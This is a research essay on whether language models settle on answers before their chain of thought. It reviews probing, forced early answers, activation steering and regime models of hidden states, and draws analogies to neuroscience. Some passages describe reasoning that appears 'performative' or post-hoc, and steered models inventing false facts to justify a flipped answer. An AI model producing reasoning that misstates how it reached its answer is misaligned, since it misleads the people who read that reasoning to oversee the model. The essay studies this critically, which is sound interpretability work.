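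From about layer 5 to layer 19, a probe trained on one layer worked on many others, much like the square pattern that a stable code produces. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 scored below chance on earlier layers and labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode sentences towards the usual order.

The 99.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe also gave that label to 98.0% of the sentences that really had the usual order. It put nearly everything in one category, and King and Dehaene distrust percentages for this reason. The AUC below 0.5 and the probe's weights, which changed sign around layer 22, are better evidence of a reversal. But a reversed sign shows only that measurements that used to indicate one order now indicate the other. It doesn't show that the model has converted the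 sentence. The probe also worked from four summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the hidden states, so it may have picked up a change in their overall spread. Zacharopoulos and colleagues accept that they would need an intervention, such as ablating the late layers, to establish their reading.

### Before the reasoning begins

In a chain of thought, time is measured by token position. A probe is first useful at the end of the prompt, when the model has read the question but written nothing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put a probe on the colon after "Let's think step by step". They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

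Their probe is very simple. They averaged the hidden states of the training examples that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new example scores high if its hidden state points in the direction of w. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe did best on the tasks where reasoning helped least:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
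|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The other models followed roughly the same pattern. Their probes reached only 0.69 to 0.78 on logical deduction, but all exceeded 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, although a misleading chain of thought could change many answers.

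They then steered the model by adding a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, pushing "yes" answers towards "no" and the reverse. This flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to w. The flip rate from random pushes also approached 50% at high strength, as expected from a model reduced to guessing between two options. Some of the steered models invented facts to support the new answer, and one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

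An agent's choice of action matters at least as much as its yes-or-no answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could predict if a reasoning model would call a tool or reply without one. They trained separate probes at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it, in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On both benchmarks, the probe before the first reasoning token had an AUC above 0.9. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early and late probes agreed on more than 80% of examples.

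Steering along the tool-call direction changed the model's choice in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. With the strongest steering, and with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

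As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no choices flipped. When steering did change the model's choice, the reasoning often adapted to the new choice. In one example, the model was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" but had only a volume control. Without steering, it explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

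But neither group steered only before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, and Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. The results show that a direction found early can influence the answer, but steering might have the same effect on a model whose answer was still undetermined as it generated the reasoning. To test whether the answer was decided early, researchers would have to change only the early hidden states and let the model compute the later ones without further steering.

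Even if a probe accurately predicts a model's answer, the model may not have chosen that answer yet. These models usually answer correctly, so a probe that only detects something wrong with a sentence about sport will also predict the answer "implausible".

### Stopping the model partway

A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these forced answers with probes and with a second language model that identified from the text which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached so far. The paper studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion).

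On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, well before the reader could identify it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model. The model's capability also matters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance even on MMLU.

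Ordinary probes, which use activity from one token at a time, failed almost completely in this study. Boppana and colleagues succeeded with attention probes, which learn which of the tokens so far to use. This fits the way a transformer keeps information about earlier tokens. But it also means that an answer "readable at token 500" is readable from the first 500 tokens together, whereas a brain decoder works on activity at a single moment.

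In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after every sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer. They mainly used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Averaged over their tasks, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When it had to choose one tool from a fixed set, it almost never changed its answer.

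The step after which the answer no longer changes is the commitment point. Suppose a model reasons for six sentences and gives these forced answers:

| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D |
| Confidence | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The answer changes for the last time at sentence 4. The B at sentence 2 is a brief flip. Such flips occurred about three times per response on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Datta and colleagues smooth them out by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences.

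Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead place the commitment point at the largest jump in confidence, which would be sentence 5. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change in confidence. The commitment point came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Corrupting numbers before that point changed the answer far more often than corrupting them after it.

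Scalena and colleagues left out every response in which the model was already right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Reasoning helped in all the remaining cases, so confidence had to rise at some point, but it didn't have to rise so abruptly. We can't tell from this sample how often models commit to an answer before they start reasoning, which is the case that Cox and colleagues studied.

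Several of the groups saved computation by stopping models early. Boppana and colleagues cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. This shows that the remaining text was mostly unnecessary for getting the answer right. It is weaker evidence that the model had already settled on its answer. A student who guesses correctly and then does the calculation also has the same answer before and after, but the calculation could have changed that answer if the guess had been wrong.

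### Arithmetic worked out along the way

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Datta and colleagues. They gave models small chains of sums, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models wrote out the steps, first B = 5 and then A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a probe for every token and layer to read each variable's value.

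They tested nine models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families on problems of this form. The best probes identified the final answer in only 18 to 26% of cases before the models began reasoning, but in 93 to 100% during the reasoning. The probes couldn't read a value reliably until the equation where the model wrote it down. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, the probes never read its value well, which suggests that the model didn't compute it.

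Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states with ones from another problem. Replacing states in the written reasoning could change the final answer, but replacing states in the original question could not once the model had finished reasoning. The answer depended most on the latest steps. This makes it much less likely that the model had stored the answer in advance. A failed probe alone can't prove that a value is absent, because the model might encode it in a form the probe can't read.

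The results disagree mostly because they come from different tasks. Without writing anything down, a small model can judge whether a sentence about football sounds right, but it struggles to carry a result from one sum to the next. Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction, which is also where reasoning generally helped their models most. GPQA-Diamond fits the same pattern, at least for DeepSeek-R1. There is no single answer to whether models decide before they reason, and a result from one set of questions is weak evidence about another.

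### The word about to be written

A more fundamental objection is that a probe may detect the words the model is about to write rather than a conclusion it has reached. Suppose the web-shop agent writes "The fault could be in the tax function" before it settles on the duplicated line. Just before the word "tax", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe for the agent's conclusion might therefore read "tax function" there, although the agent is only considering it. If the agent were about to write its real conclusion, the same probe would seem to have found a decision, even if it had detected only the upcoming words.

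In November 2026, Han, Kim and Jeon designed an experiment to separate the two, reported in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They used an artificial reasoning task with several candidate answers and no surface cues to the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems by writing out its reasoning. In 353 of its correct responses, they found a point where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on the model's activity at these points to predict the candidate about to appear, and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

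The two probes have different chance levels. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in five. The next candidate is always a wrong answer here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed one time in four. Averaged over problems with different numbers of candidates, chance was 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the next candidate.

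The probe for the next candidate was right in 0.966 of cases and the probe for the final answer in 0.221. The emission gap is the difference between the two after subtracting chance from each:

emission gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

The published figure is 0.696, presumably because of rounding. The hidden state revealed the next candidate almost perfectly and the final answer hardly at all. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B the gap was already large at layer 20 of 32, so it wasn't confined to the last layer, where one would expect the next word to dominate.

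The final answer did become readable when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. It fell back to 0.389 two tokens after the answer appeared. A researcher who saw only this rise might well conclude that the model reached its answer at that point.

Han and colleagues checked whether their probe was too weak to find the final answer. They added an artificial signal for the right candidate to the hidden states and trained the probe again. Its accuracy rose to 0.975 with the full signal and to 0.317 with a tenth of it, well above the 0.221 without an added signal. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of that kind, but the model might still encode its answer in a different form.

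Han and colleagues also swapped the whole hidden state at layer 20 just before one candidate with the state from just before another. The next candidate the model named changed accordingly in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The hidden state at that point therefore strongly controlled the next candidate but had little visible effect on the final answer. They treat this result as exploratory. They also tried to steer the model along the probe's direction, but that attempt failed its check, so they draw no conclusion from it.

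They then found a counterexample in Qwen3-8B, which they tested on MMLU questions with reasoning switched on, using an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer scored 0.628 above its baseline, while the probe for the next option letter scored only 0.230 above its own. The gap was −0.398, so this time the final answer was much easier to read. It was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, which shows that the probe was detecting the model's answer rather than the correct one.

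The two experiments differed in model, task, type of probe and positions, and nobody knows which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to vary these separately, but some of their probes failed to train. In an exploratory test on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B gave a similar result to Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model is probably not the whole explanation.

The objection is strongest against a probe used partway through reasoning, when the model is naming one option after another. It is much weaker against the probes that Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues used before the reasoning began, because the model isn't about to write its answer at that point. It doesn't apply to forced answers, which don't rely on a probe. Kudo and colleagues' probes read each value just as the model is about to write it, so they can't separate computing a number from preparing to write it. Their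 finding that the answer is missing before then doesn't depend on that distinction.

Han and colleagues' remedy takes little extra work. Anyone who trains a probe for the final answer can train another for the next candidate at the same place and report both.

### Libet's clock

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar inference for decades. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that begins a second or more before a person makes a spontaneous movement. Benjamin Libet later asked people to watch a fast clock, move whenever they felt like it, and report where the clock's hand had been when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

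Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed another explanation. Brain activity fluctuates all the time. The instruction to move at some point brings it closer to a threshold, and the person moves when a random fluctuation carries it across. Their model updates the activity x in small steps:

new x = old x + push − leak × old x + noise

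The push comes from the general instruction to move, and the leak pulls the activity back down. Nothing in the model plans a movement in advance. The readiness potential appears when researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity leading up to it. Every recording ends with the activity crossing the threshold, so the average climbs towards it. Similarly, if a share price wandered at random, averaging the hours before each time it first reached 100 would show a steady rise, although nothing had been driving the price towards 100.

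Schurger and colleagues fitted their model to how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also played clicks at unpredictable times and told people to move as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses followed a drift in the EEG that began before the click, and so before people could have been preparing to respond to it. On this account, the decision to move comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge.

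The question remains open. Schurger and colleagues say their results offer a possible explanation of the readiness potential but don't prove it. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) calls the evidence for the noise account only indirect so far, and *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the signal's meaning as contested.

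In language models, as in the brain, an early signal can predict a choice without being the decision. Schurger and colleagues would keep the word "decision" for the commitment itself, and doing the same for language models would help. The early and late tool-call probes agreed more than 80% of the time, so the choice could still have changed in a good number of cases. "The model leans towards calling a tool" describes that evidence better than "the model has decided".

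It also warns against working backwards from the outcome. Researchers who trace back only from finished answers will find early signs of those answers, so they should also start from the early signs and count how often a different answer follows. Fluctuations in the brain can come close to the threshold for movement without crossing it, and researchers who study only completed movements miss them.

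The parallel also fails in other ways. Han and colleagues' rival explanation involves a definite piece of information, the next candidate, which the model needs in order to write, rather than noise. Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, whereas a question about sport or arithmetic has a right answer, and an early signal may reflect evidence in the prompt. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the participants had already decided to move and left only the exact timing open. The model studies mostly concern which answer will come, and none has a counterpart to the conscious urge that made Libet's result famous.

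Randomness also enters a model in a different place, only when the next token is drawn. Researchers can therefore stop the model before its first word of reasoning, let it continue a hundred times from that point, and count the answers. If 98 of the continuations end in "yes", the outcome was nearly settled before the reasoning began, whereas 60 would mean that "yes" was only somewhat more likely. Schurger and colleagues had to infer such odds from averages because they could not return a brain to the same state.

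## Describing reasoning as movement between states

A probe tracks one piece of information, such as the eventual answer, through a chain of thought. Neuroscientists also study how the activity of many neurons changes as a whole, without deciding beforehand what it encodes. They describe the activity as a path and ask whether different stretches follow different rules. Since 2025, several groups have tried this on the hidden states of language models, and others have divided the reasoning text itself.

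### From many neurons to a path

If a researcher records 100 neurons, each moment of the recording is a list of 100 numbers, or one point in a space with 100 dimensions. The activity of many neurons rises and falls together, so a few numbers often capture much of the variation. Principal component analysis, the simplest way to get these numbers, finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points in time order along the first few directions gives a path, known as a trajectory.

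Neuroscientists then fit a model of how the path continues. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, survey these models. One of the most basic is the linear dynamical system:

yₜ = C xₜ + d + noise

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise

Here y is the recorded activity, x is the short list of underlying numbers, and u is input from outside. C and d convert x into the expected activity of each neuron, and A and B determine the next value of x.

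One fixed rule is often too simple, because an animal's neurons may behave differently when it is attentive and when it is not. A hidden Markov model assumes that the system is always in one of a few regimes, which the researcher can't observe directly. The next regime depends only on the present one:

P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

where z is the regime and T is a table of probabilities. Each regime has its own distribution of recorded activity, and the activity at each moment is a random draw from the distribution of the current regime.

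Suppose a regime in a chain of thought has a 0.9 probability of continuing from one sentence to the next. It then lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 sentences on average, but individual lengths vary widely. One run in ten ends after a single sentence, and 35% (0.9¹⁰) last longer than ten. In this model of the reasoning, the chance of leaving the regime is 0.1 after every sentence, however long the regime has lasted.

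A switching dynamical system combines the two ideas. Each regime has its own rule of movement:

xₜ₊₁ = A(zₜ) xₜ + b(zₜ) + noise

For example, let x be a single number. In regime 1, the next x is 0.5x + 5, so x drifts towards 10. In regime 2, the next x is 0.5x, so x drifts towards 0. From x = 4, regime 1 leads to 7 and regime 2 leads to 2. If the regimes are equally common, the best prediction without knowing the regime is 4.5, which is wrong by 2.5 every time.

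The fitting program starts from a guess about which moments belong to which regime, fits a rule to each group, reassigns the moments and repeats. It returns as many regimes as the researcher asks for, whether or not they exist. Researchers therefore fit models with different numbers of regimes and choose between them using a criterion that penalises extra regimes.

### Regimes in hidden states

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence in chains of thought from eight models. This gave them about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps on arithmetic, everyday reasoning and factual questions. They kept 40 dimensions, which captured about half of the variation.

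A single linear rule predicted the next state with an R² of 0.51. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, and a perfect prediction scores 1.) The errors fell into clusters, which suggested that more than one rule applied, and a model with four regimes reached 0.68 on trajectories not used to fit it. A second test gave a cleaner comparison because both versions used the same 40 dimensions. In that test, the model scored 0.74 with four regimes and 0.58 with one.

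That is a substantial gain, but it depends on the language model. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics scored 0.73 on the same task and 0.65 on a different set of questions. On Mistral-7B, it scored only 0.48 and 0.37. The drop isn't surprising, since nothing in separate training makes two models use the same directions for the same things.

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes are phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, putting an answer together or being stuck in a failure loop. The fit found only clusters of prediction errors, so these names are an interpretation. The regimes have a clearer meaning in their second experiment, where they inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two models and repeatedly measured how strongly each model endorsed the false claim. Three regimes corresponded to rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it. The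 fitted system's accuracy in predicting whether the model would end up accepting the claim was 0.88 for Llama-2-70B and 0.85 for Gemma-7B. The paper reports the accuracy of the best simpler method as 0.78 in its text but 0.68 in its table.

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to reason changes its regimes. They compared four ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning. They reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions using a method based on CEBRA, a tool for relating neural recordings to behaviour. The method trains a small network to place neighbouring sentences from the same solution close together, and distant sentences or sentences from other problems far apart.

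Both versions of Qwen-14B solved the same 1,116 grade-school problems correctly. With five regimes, the average chance of staying in a regime on these problems rose from 0.71 before reasoning training to 0.90 after it, and the average run grew from 2.86 to 8.65 sentences. The formula above gives ten sentences for 0.90, but it is only a rough guide here because the regimes differ in how long they last and the end of a solution cuts the last run short.

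When the number of regimes could vary, the effect on persistence was much less regular:

| Model | Regimes in use, before → after | Chance of staying | Distance from random switching | Chance of staying minus 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
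| Qwen-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Harrasse and colleagues put most weight on the distance from random switching, which rose in every model. It measures how far the table of switching probabilities is from one in which every regime is equally likely to come next. If staying is more likely than under random switching, and each switch to another regime is less likely, this distance equals the chance of staying minus 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. This formula, applied in the last column, reproduces the published averages to within 0.02. In Qwen-14B the chance of staying hardly changed, so the rise came almost entirely from using more regimes. Reasoning models also write longer solutions, and the extra data may itself have justified more regimes.

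The comparisons with exactly five regimes avoid this problem. In these comparisons, reasoning training raised the chance of staying in the same regime for all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. The result also held when CEBRA no longer treated neighbouring sentences as related, an assumption that might have created the persistence.

Using regimes improved prediction only slightly. In the six pairs of models and datasets with published figures, R² rose by 0.04 to 0.12 over a single linear rule, and it always rose more for the ordinary model than for the reasoning model. Some of this gain may come from hindsight, because the program infers each sentence's regime from the whole solution, including the next sentence, which it then has to predict. Hindsight can't explain all of the gain, because the gain turned negative when the researchers shuffled the sentences and refitted the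 system.

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to show that the regimes affect the model's reasoning. They steered the ordinary models towards the movements typical of the reasoning models, using problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts. The steered models solved 22 to 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts. They compare this with a baseline of zero, but it is zero only because of how they chose the problems. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight more attempts without steering. A second set of unsteered attempts would have been a fairer comparison.

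### Movement without regimes

Other researchers measure how far the hidden state moves without sorting the movement into regimes. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, took the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring tokens at each layer:

change(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

They averaged these distances over the whole solution, giving more weight to the layers that changed each token's hidden state most. In reasoning models, this average was higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, especially in mathematics and science. The difference was smaller in ordinary models and on questions that mostly required knowledge.

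The score is less useful than this suggests, because correct solutions also tend to be shorter. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the score separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.78 across five reasoning models. Token count alone gave 0.63 to 0.78. Furuya and Tanimura found that the score still separated right from wrong among solutions of similar length, but they report this test for only one model. When they trained a model on worked solutions to the test problems, its accuracy rose slightly while the score fell. They take this to mean that the model was relying more on memory and less on reasoning, though they say their experiments don't isolate a cause.

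Some models reason without writing text. COCONUT, for example, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would read the token it had just written. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared COCONUT with a similar method, CODI, on 8,792 grade-school problems. Both used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters and took six hidden steps per problem. The researchers compared the size of each step with the one before:

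λ = log(size of this step / size of the previous step)

If a step of length 4 is followed by one of length 2, λ is log 0.5, or −0.69. CODI's values were mostly negative, so its steps mostly shrank. COCONUT's values rose to a sharp positive peak at the third step. Duraipandian and colleagues call CODI stable and COCONUT unstable, and suggest that COCONUT is exploring several solutions at the peak. They add that only an intervention could confirm this, and that a path can settle on a wrong answer. Six steps are very few for judging whether a system is stable.

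### Dividing up the text

The mathematician and education researcher Alan Schoenfeld studied problem solving by filming students and mathematicians as they thought aloud, then dividing each session into episodes such as reading, planning and exploring. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides 410,991 sentences of output from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems, using eight labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor and answer. GPT-5 assigned the labels, which matched human labels on 86% of a test sample.

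The reasoning models whose full text was available spent 9 to 14% of their tokens exploring, compared with less than 3% in the ordinary models. They also often alternated between exploring and checking their progress, while the ordinary models mostly moved straight towards carrying out a solution. In 500 solutions from five reasoning models, moving from exploring to monitoring or renewed analysis was associated with correct answers, while moving from exploring directly to verification or a final answer was associated with wrong ones. These are correlations, and a hard problem could cause both a long search and a wrong answer.

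*Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues, November 2026) separates lasting activities, called modes, from brief events. A model can check one number in the middle of a derivation without leaving it. About a quarter of the checks in the paper's data occurred outside verification mode, so a scheme with one label per sentence would have to drop either the check or the derivation.

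The main finding is that the model changed mode more often after a failed attempt. It did so in the next segment in 36.7% of cases, compared with 11.8% at similar points without a failed attempt. These points were matched for model, mode, time already spent in that mode and position in the solution. After completing a subgoal, the figures were 28.1% and 7.4%. The matching rules out several simple explanations. It can't rule out that the "failed attempt" label is given to sentences in which the model also announces the change of mode, such as "that doesn't work, so let me try something else".

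They also found that the chance of leaving a mode depends on how long it has lasted, which a simple hidden Markov model doesn't allow. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the chance rose from 7.6% after one segment to 13.5% after 9 to 16. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it fell from 54.3% to 7.2%. The fall could occur even if each mode had a constant chance of ending, provided some modes are brief and others long, because the brief ones end first and those that remain are mostly long. Mixing brief and long modes can't produce a rise, so the BIG-Bench Hard result is better evidence against the simple model, unless switching becomes more common later in a solution.

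### One hidden state is not the full state

All the regime models assume that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the next step. The assumption is reasonable for a brain, because whatever a brain retains of its past is part of its present state. A recording of 100 neurons misses most of that state, but neuroscientists can capture more of it by recording more of the brain at once.

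A single hidden state doesn't capture a transformer's full state, because the model also looks back at earlier tokens. Its full state is the whole text so far, or equivalently the results it has stored for every token at every layer. At token 500, the 40-layer model behind the web-shop agent has produced 20,000 hidden states. Carson and Reisizadeh's method would use one of them, reduced to 40 numbers. Anderson (2026) acknowledges in *The Geometry of Thought* that the computation depends on the history, while the recorded hidden states are only points in a space.

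Missing history can even be mistaken for a difference in regime. Suppose two solutions both reach the sentence "So the total is 12" with nearly the same hidden state at the full stop, but one began with a weekly price and the other with a monthly price. In the next sentence, the model attends to the price again and the two solutions diverge. A program given only the hidden states at the full stops will find two different movements from nearly the same state, and may assign them to two regimes.

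Harrasse and colleagues tested whether each regime depends only on the one before it. If so, applying the table of one-sentence transition probabilities twice should give the transition probabilities over two sentences. The reasoning models' regimes came closer to this than shuffled sequences did, but that is weak evidence. The test also covers only the sequence of regime labels, so it doesn't show that the hidden state contains all the history the model uses.

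This objection doesn't affect the results that only describe the recordings. Four regimes do predict the next hidden state better than one, and runs do get longer after reasoning training, whatever the cause. Furuya and Tanimura's score is also unaffected, because it measures movement without assuming what drives it. Claims about stability are harder to defend. A ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl stays there, but a transformer whose hidden state has stopped changing still has a longer text to draw on at the next step, so its state may start changing again. This applies to COCONUT and CODI too, because they can attend to the question and to their earlier hidden steps.

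Karpov and colleagues have the strongest case because they started from the text. One of their prediction models read the text of up to 256 segments, and adding modes and events still improved its predictions in 70 of 76 groups of data, typically by 7%. They also built a smaller model that kept a running memory of events. Erasing that memory at each change of mode made its predictions slightly worse, raising the error from 0.565 to 0.571. Earlier events therefore still carried some information after the mode changed, so the current mode wasn't the full state.

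Another problem with measuring a path's shape is that random points also have a shape. For three unrelated points a, b and c, the steps between them are b − a and c − b. Because b is added in one and subtracted in the other, the steps point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.5 in a space of many dimensions. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one.) Anderson reports an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in law, science, programming and mathematics and in models of two sizes, and takes this as a sign that transformers reason by oscillating. Most of this zigzag would be expected from unrelated points, so it needs no explanation in terms of reasoning.

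### Reasoning, or topic, sentence type and position

A regime could last for ten sentences because the model is pursuing one line of thought, or because the sentences all share a topic, are all equations or all come near the end of the reasoning.

Topic affects hidden states. In the larger of Anderson's two models, it took 274 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation for legal reasoning and 501 for mathematics. But topic probably doesn't explain the regimes by itself. Carson and Reisizadeh's system lost fairly little accuracy when they applied it to another set of questions in the same model, and Harrasse and colleagues found similar switching patterns on three of their four datasets.

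Position and sentence type are more serious alternative explanations, because their patterns vary little between datasets. In Li and colleagues' data, reading came at the start, carrying out the solution peaked in the middle and verification increased towards the end. A program given only how far the solution had progressed could therefore produce long, orderly runs. Shuffling the sentences, as Harrasse and colleagues did, destroys both this order and any continuity in the reasoning, so it can't separate their effects.

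Direct evidence links the regimes to sentence type. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role. In Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. The researchers interpret this as specialisation for different stages of reasoning, but the results would look the same if the regime simply corresponded to phrases such as "wait" and "let me check".

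The choice of layer makes this more likely. In layers near the output, the hidden state mainly determines the next token, which at the end of a sentence is the start of the next one. Regimes found there might be little more than groups of sentence openings, much as Han and colleagues' probes picked up the candidate about to be named. Harrasse and colleagues recommend middle layers for this reason, but the figures in their main comparison come from the last layer in at least three of the four models. Carson and Reisizadeh used only the last layer.

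Researchers could also apply Karpov and colleagues' matching to hidden states, comparing sentences of the same type, at the same position and on the same topic, to see whether the regime still helps to predict what comes next. As another check, they could give the finished solution to a second model that only reads it. If the same regimes appeared in the second model's hidden states, they would probably reflect the text, since that model had no problem to solve. Karpov and colleagues say their own labels do not describe a model's private internal reasoning.

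## Changing one reasoning step and measuring what follows

Probes and regimes describe a model's activity while it reasons. To find out which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on, researchers have to disturb the reasoning. Brain researchers likewise learn from disruption when they study lesions, apply timed pulses to the brain, or compare patients with opposite impairments.

### Three designs from brain research

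In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember much of his childhood, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. The lesion showed that people need this region to form such memories. Like any lesion, it couldn't show whether they need it during an event or in the hours afterwards.

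In 1989, Vahe Amassian and colleagues tested when people need the visual cortex to see. They flashed three letters on a screen and, after varying delays, gave a magnetic pulse to the back of the viewer's head. When the pulse came 80 to 100 milliseconds after the flash, people saw a blur or nothing. Much earlier or later pulses didn't make the letters harder to see.

Molaison could also repeat a short string of digits as well as most people. Around 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., with damage elsewhere in the brain and the opposite problem. K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but learned new material normally. Molaison's results alone could mean that repeating digits is easier than learning new material and so survives more damage. Difficulty can't explain both patients, so the two kinds of memory must depend on partly separate processes.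 This pattern is called a double dissociation, and Katharina Dobs's team also found it when they lesioned a network that recognised both faces and objects.

### Replacing a sentence a hundred times

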